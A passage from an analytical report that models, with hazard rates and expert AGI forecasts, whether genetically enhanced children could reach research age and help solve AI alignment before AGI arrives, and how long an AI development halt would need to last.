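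The choice matters more for the expert panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI's impact in 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be at least comparable to agriculture's. That threshold is closer to this report's definition of transformative AI than the panel's strict definition of AGI is. Yet the experts' AGI dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2040, so some of them must think that AI can transform the world without outperforming professionals at nearly everything. If they are right, transformative AI could arrive before AGI as the panel defines it, and the 60% chance of no AGI by 2050 would overstate the chance that the world is still much the same then. People might still be in control of a transformed world, however.

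### The chance that a cohort born in 2030 is in time

A hazard rate is the probability that something happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard h, the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of year y, counting from the end of 2026, is

P(T > y) = (1 − h)^(y − 2026)

A child born in 2030 will be 23 in 2053, 31 in 2061 and 40 in 2070, so those are the years to compare with the forecasts. The last row of the table uses the expert panel's overall probabilities, interpolated linearly between the years the panel gave.

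| Assumption | Median date of AGI | Not by 2053 (age 23) | Not by 2061 (age 31) | Not by 2070 (age 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2049 | 44% | 34% | 26% |
| 5% a year | 2040 | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| 10% a year | 2033 | 6% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Expert panel | About 2057 | 56% | 45% | 37% |

A 10% hazard gives a median close to Metaculus's, and a 5% hazard gives one close to AI Impacts's. With a 5% hazard, a child born in 2030 has a one-in-six chance of starting research at 31 before AGI arrives. The chance is about one in five at 26, the central estimate of the age at which an enhanced researcher would first make a useful contribution. A birth year of 2030 is optimistic for anything except ordinary embryo selection. The heavily edited cohort born in 2040 would turn 31 in 2071, so its chances at that age are slightly below those in the last column.

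A constant hazard is a particularly poor assumption for people who think AGI is probably close. In August, for example, Halstead gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030, which implies a hazard of about 24% a year until then. He gave an 80% chance by January 2035, so half of the remaining probability falls in the next five years, which implies a hazard of about 13% a year. The AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, gave one reason for such a decline: the supply of computing power and human researchers will grow more slowly later on.

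The hazard might drop after 2035, because if the current approach has not worked by then, it may be missing something important. If the hazard dropped to 3% a year, the chance of no automated coder by the end of 2061 would be about 9%, compared with 2.5% if the hazard were always 10%. The children therefore have a better chance of contributing before automation under the forecast that makes an automated coder more likely in the short run. Halstead has since moved to earlier dates, so his present figure is presumably lower than 9%.

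### What is gained by starting sooner

A small chance of success can still justify the work if a donation makes the children arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, estimates how much that would reduce the risk. If a method of enhancement becomes available in s₁ years instead of s₂, the benefit is the probability that AGI would have arrived between the two dates on which the plan would succeed:

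benefit = ∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

Here f(t) is the probability density for the plan taking t years once the method exists, and F is the probability that AGI has destroyed the world by a given time.

In his main example, nothing useful happens for the first 20 years, while the children grow up. They then solve alignment in ten stages, one after another, each of which takes two years on average. The hazard of ruin by AGI is 5% a year. With a constant hazard, the integral reduces to a product that anyone can check on a calculator:

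(0.95⁵ − 0.95¹⁰) × 0.95²⁰ × (1 + 2λ)⁻¹⁰, where λ = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051

= 0.175 × 0.358 × 0.377 ≈ 0.0236

The first factor compares having the method in five years with having it in ten. The second is the chance of getting through 20 years of childhood without AGI, and the third is the chance of getting through the ten stages. Their product matches his figure of 0.023, so having the method five years sooner would reduce the risk of extinction by a little over two percentage points. The plan would still fail about 90% of the time, since the chance of finishing before AGI is 10.4% if the method is ready in five years and 8.1% if it is ready in ten.

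Twenty years is optimistic, because eminent innovators now start at about 31. Each extra year of waiting multiplies the benefit by 0.95, and 0.95¹¹ is 0.57, so replacing 20 with 31 reduces the benefit from 0.0236 to 0.0134. If the method is ready in five years, the chance of finishing in time also falls, to 5.9%. The table gives the benefit of starting in 5 years instead of 10 for other hazards and for the central starting age of 26.

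| Yearly hazard | 20 years of waiting | 26 years | 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| 5% | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The hazard affects the benefit much more than the age does. With a 31-year wait, raising the hazard from 3% to 10% reduces the benefit by about 95%. With a 5% hazard, lengthening the wait from 20 years to 31 reduces it by 43%. At least over these ranges, people who disagree about whether this research is worth funding would therefore learn more from discussing when transformative AI will arrive than from discussing how early prodigies publish.

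In Benson-Tilsen's own forecast, the hazard varies over time. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% over the following 45, with a median of about 2075. He warned that these numbers were largely guesses. They amount to roughly one percentage point a year through the middle of the century, so bringing success forward by five years within that period would raise the chance that it comes before AGI by four or five percentage points, about twice as much as with a constant 5% hazard.

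The shape of this forecast also changes how much a long childhood reduces the plan's benefit. If the chance of AGI arriving is one percentage point in every year, a plan that succeeds in 2065 instead of 2070 gains as much as one that succeeds in 2054 instead of 2059. The extra 11 years make the plan less likely to succeed at all, but they don't reduce the value of a five-year head start unless they push the finish date into the period when AGI becomes less likely. The rule that each year of delay reduces the benefit by 5% depends entirely on assuming a constant hazard.

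Two other assumptions make the result too high. The first is that ruin is certain if AGI arrives before the plan is complete. Benson-Tilsen says readers who disagree should scale the numbers down. The second is that the enhanced people would solve alignment if they had enough time. With the model's ten stages, they have a 93% chance of solving it within 30 years of starting work, but nobody knows whether the problem has ten stages or whether greater intelligence would get people through them. If AGI would lead to disaster only half the time, and the enhanced people had an even chance of being able to solve alignment at all, the benefit would fall from 0.013 to about 0.003.

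A third of a percentage point would still be a large gain if a donation could save five years, but Benson-Tilsen admits that such a large acceleration may not be plausible. Saving one year, from ten years to nine, would be worth about 0.24 percentage points with 31 years of waiting, or 0.06 after the same two corrections. A donor would then have to compare that smaller gain with what the money could do elsewhere.

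The model also leaves out any effect that the children, or the prospect of them, might have on when AGI arrives. Such an effect could make the benefit larger or smaller.

### How long a halt would have to last

If governments halted AI development, forecasts would matter less, but the halt would probably have to be very long for enhanced children to reach research age before AGI arrives. The table shows how many years a complete halt would have to delay AGI beyond its expected date for each cohort to reach that age first.

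| AGI expected without a halt | Born 2030, age 26 | Born 2030, age 31 | Born 2040, age 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 28 years | 33 years | 43 years |
| 2032 | 24 years | 29 years | 39 years |
| 2042 | 14 years | 19 years | 29 years |
| 2050 | 6 years | 11 years | 21 years |

These figures are minimums because they only cover the time until the children start their careers. With Benson-Tilsen's average of 20 years for the ten stages, a child born in 2030 would need a 49-year halt if AGI was otherwise due in 2032. Even the 29-year halt would have to last through at least seven American presidential elections.

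AI companies have offered nothing close to this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, and how the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

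He did propose a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. It would take about 118 consecutive 90-day waits to fill 29 years. Anthropic's voluntary measures are shorter. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company set itself an experimental waiting period of 14 days and delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. Even if all such measures together added a year or two, they would cover less than a tenth of the 29 years. They might give today's researchers useful time, as Amodei intends, but they would make almost no difference to someone not yet born.

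Proposals from outside the companies call for longer delays. The slowdown in the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario would last until 2040. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Of these proposals, only the permanent ban would last long enough for genetically enhanced children to contribute to research, provided that other countries adopted it too and nobody repealed it.

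Benson-Tilsen points out in the *FAQ* that extending the halt by a year helps as much as developing the enhancement method a year sooner. Someone who expects governments to sustain a halt for 15 years but not 20 therefore has a reason to fund research on the method now. Faster development can save only so much time, though, because the children would still have to grow up.

Halting only large training runs would slow AI progress, not stop it. If new algorithms account for 40% of progress and governments freeze everything else from the end of 2026, each year's worth of progress would take two and a half years. AGI due in 2032 would arrive in about 2041, AGI due in 2042 in about 2066, and AGI due in 2050 in about 2086. The 40% is an assumption, but on these numbers, with a permanent freeze on computing power, the child born in 2030 would reach 31 before AGI arrived if AGI had been at least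 14 years away when the freeze began. If AGI had been six years away, the child would be 11 when it arrived.
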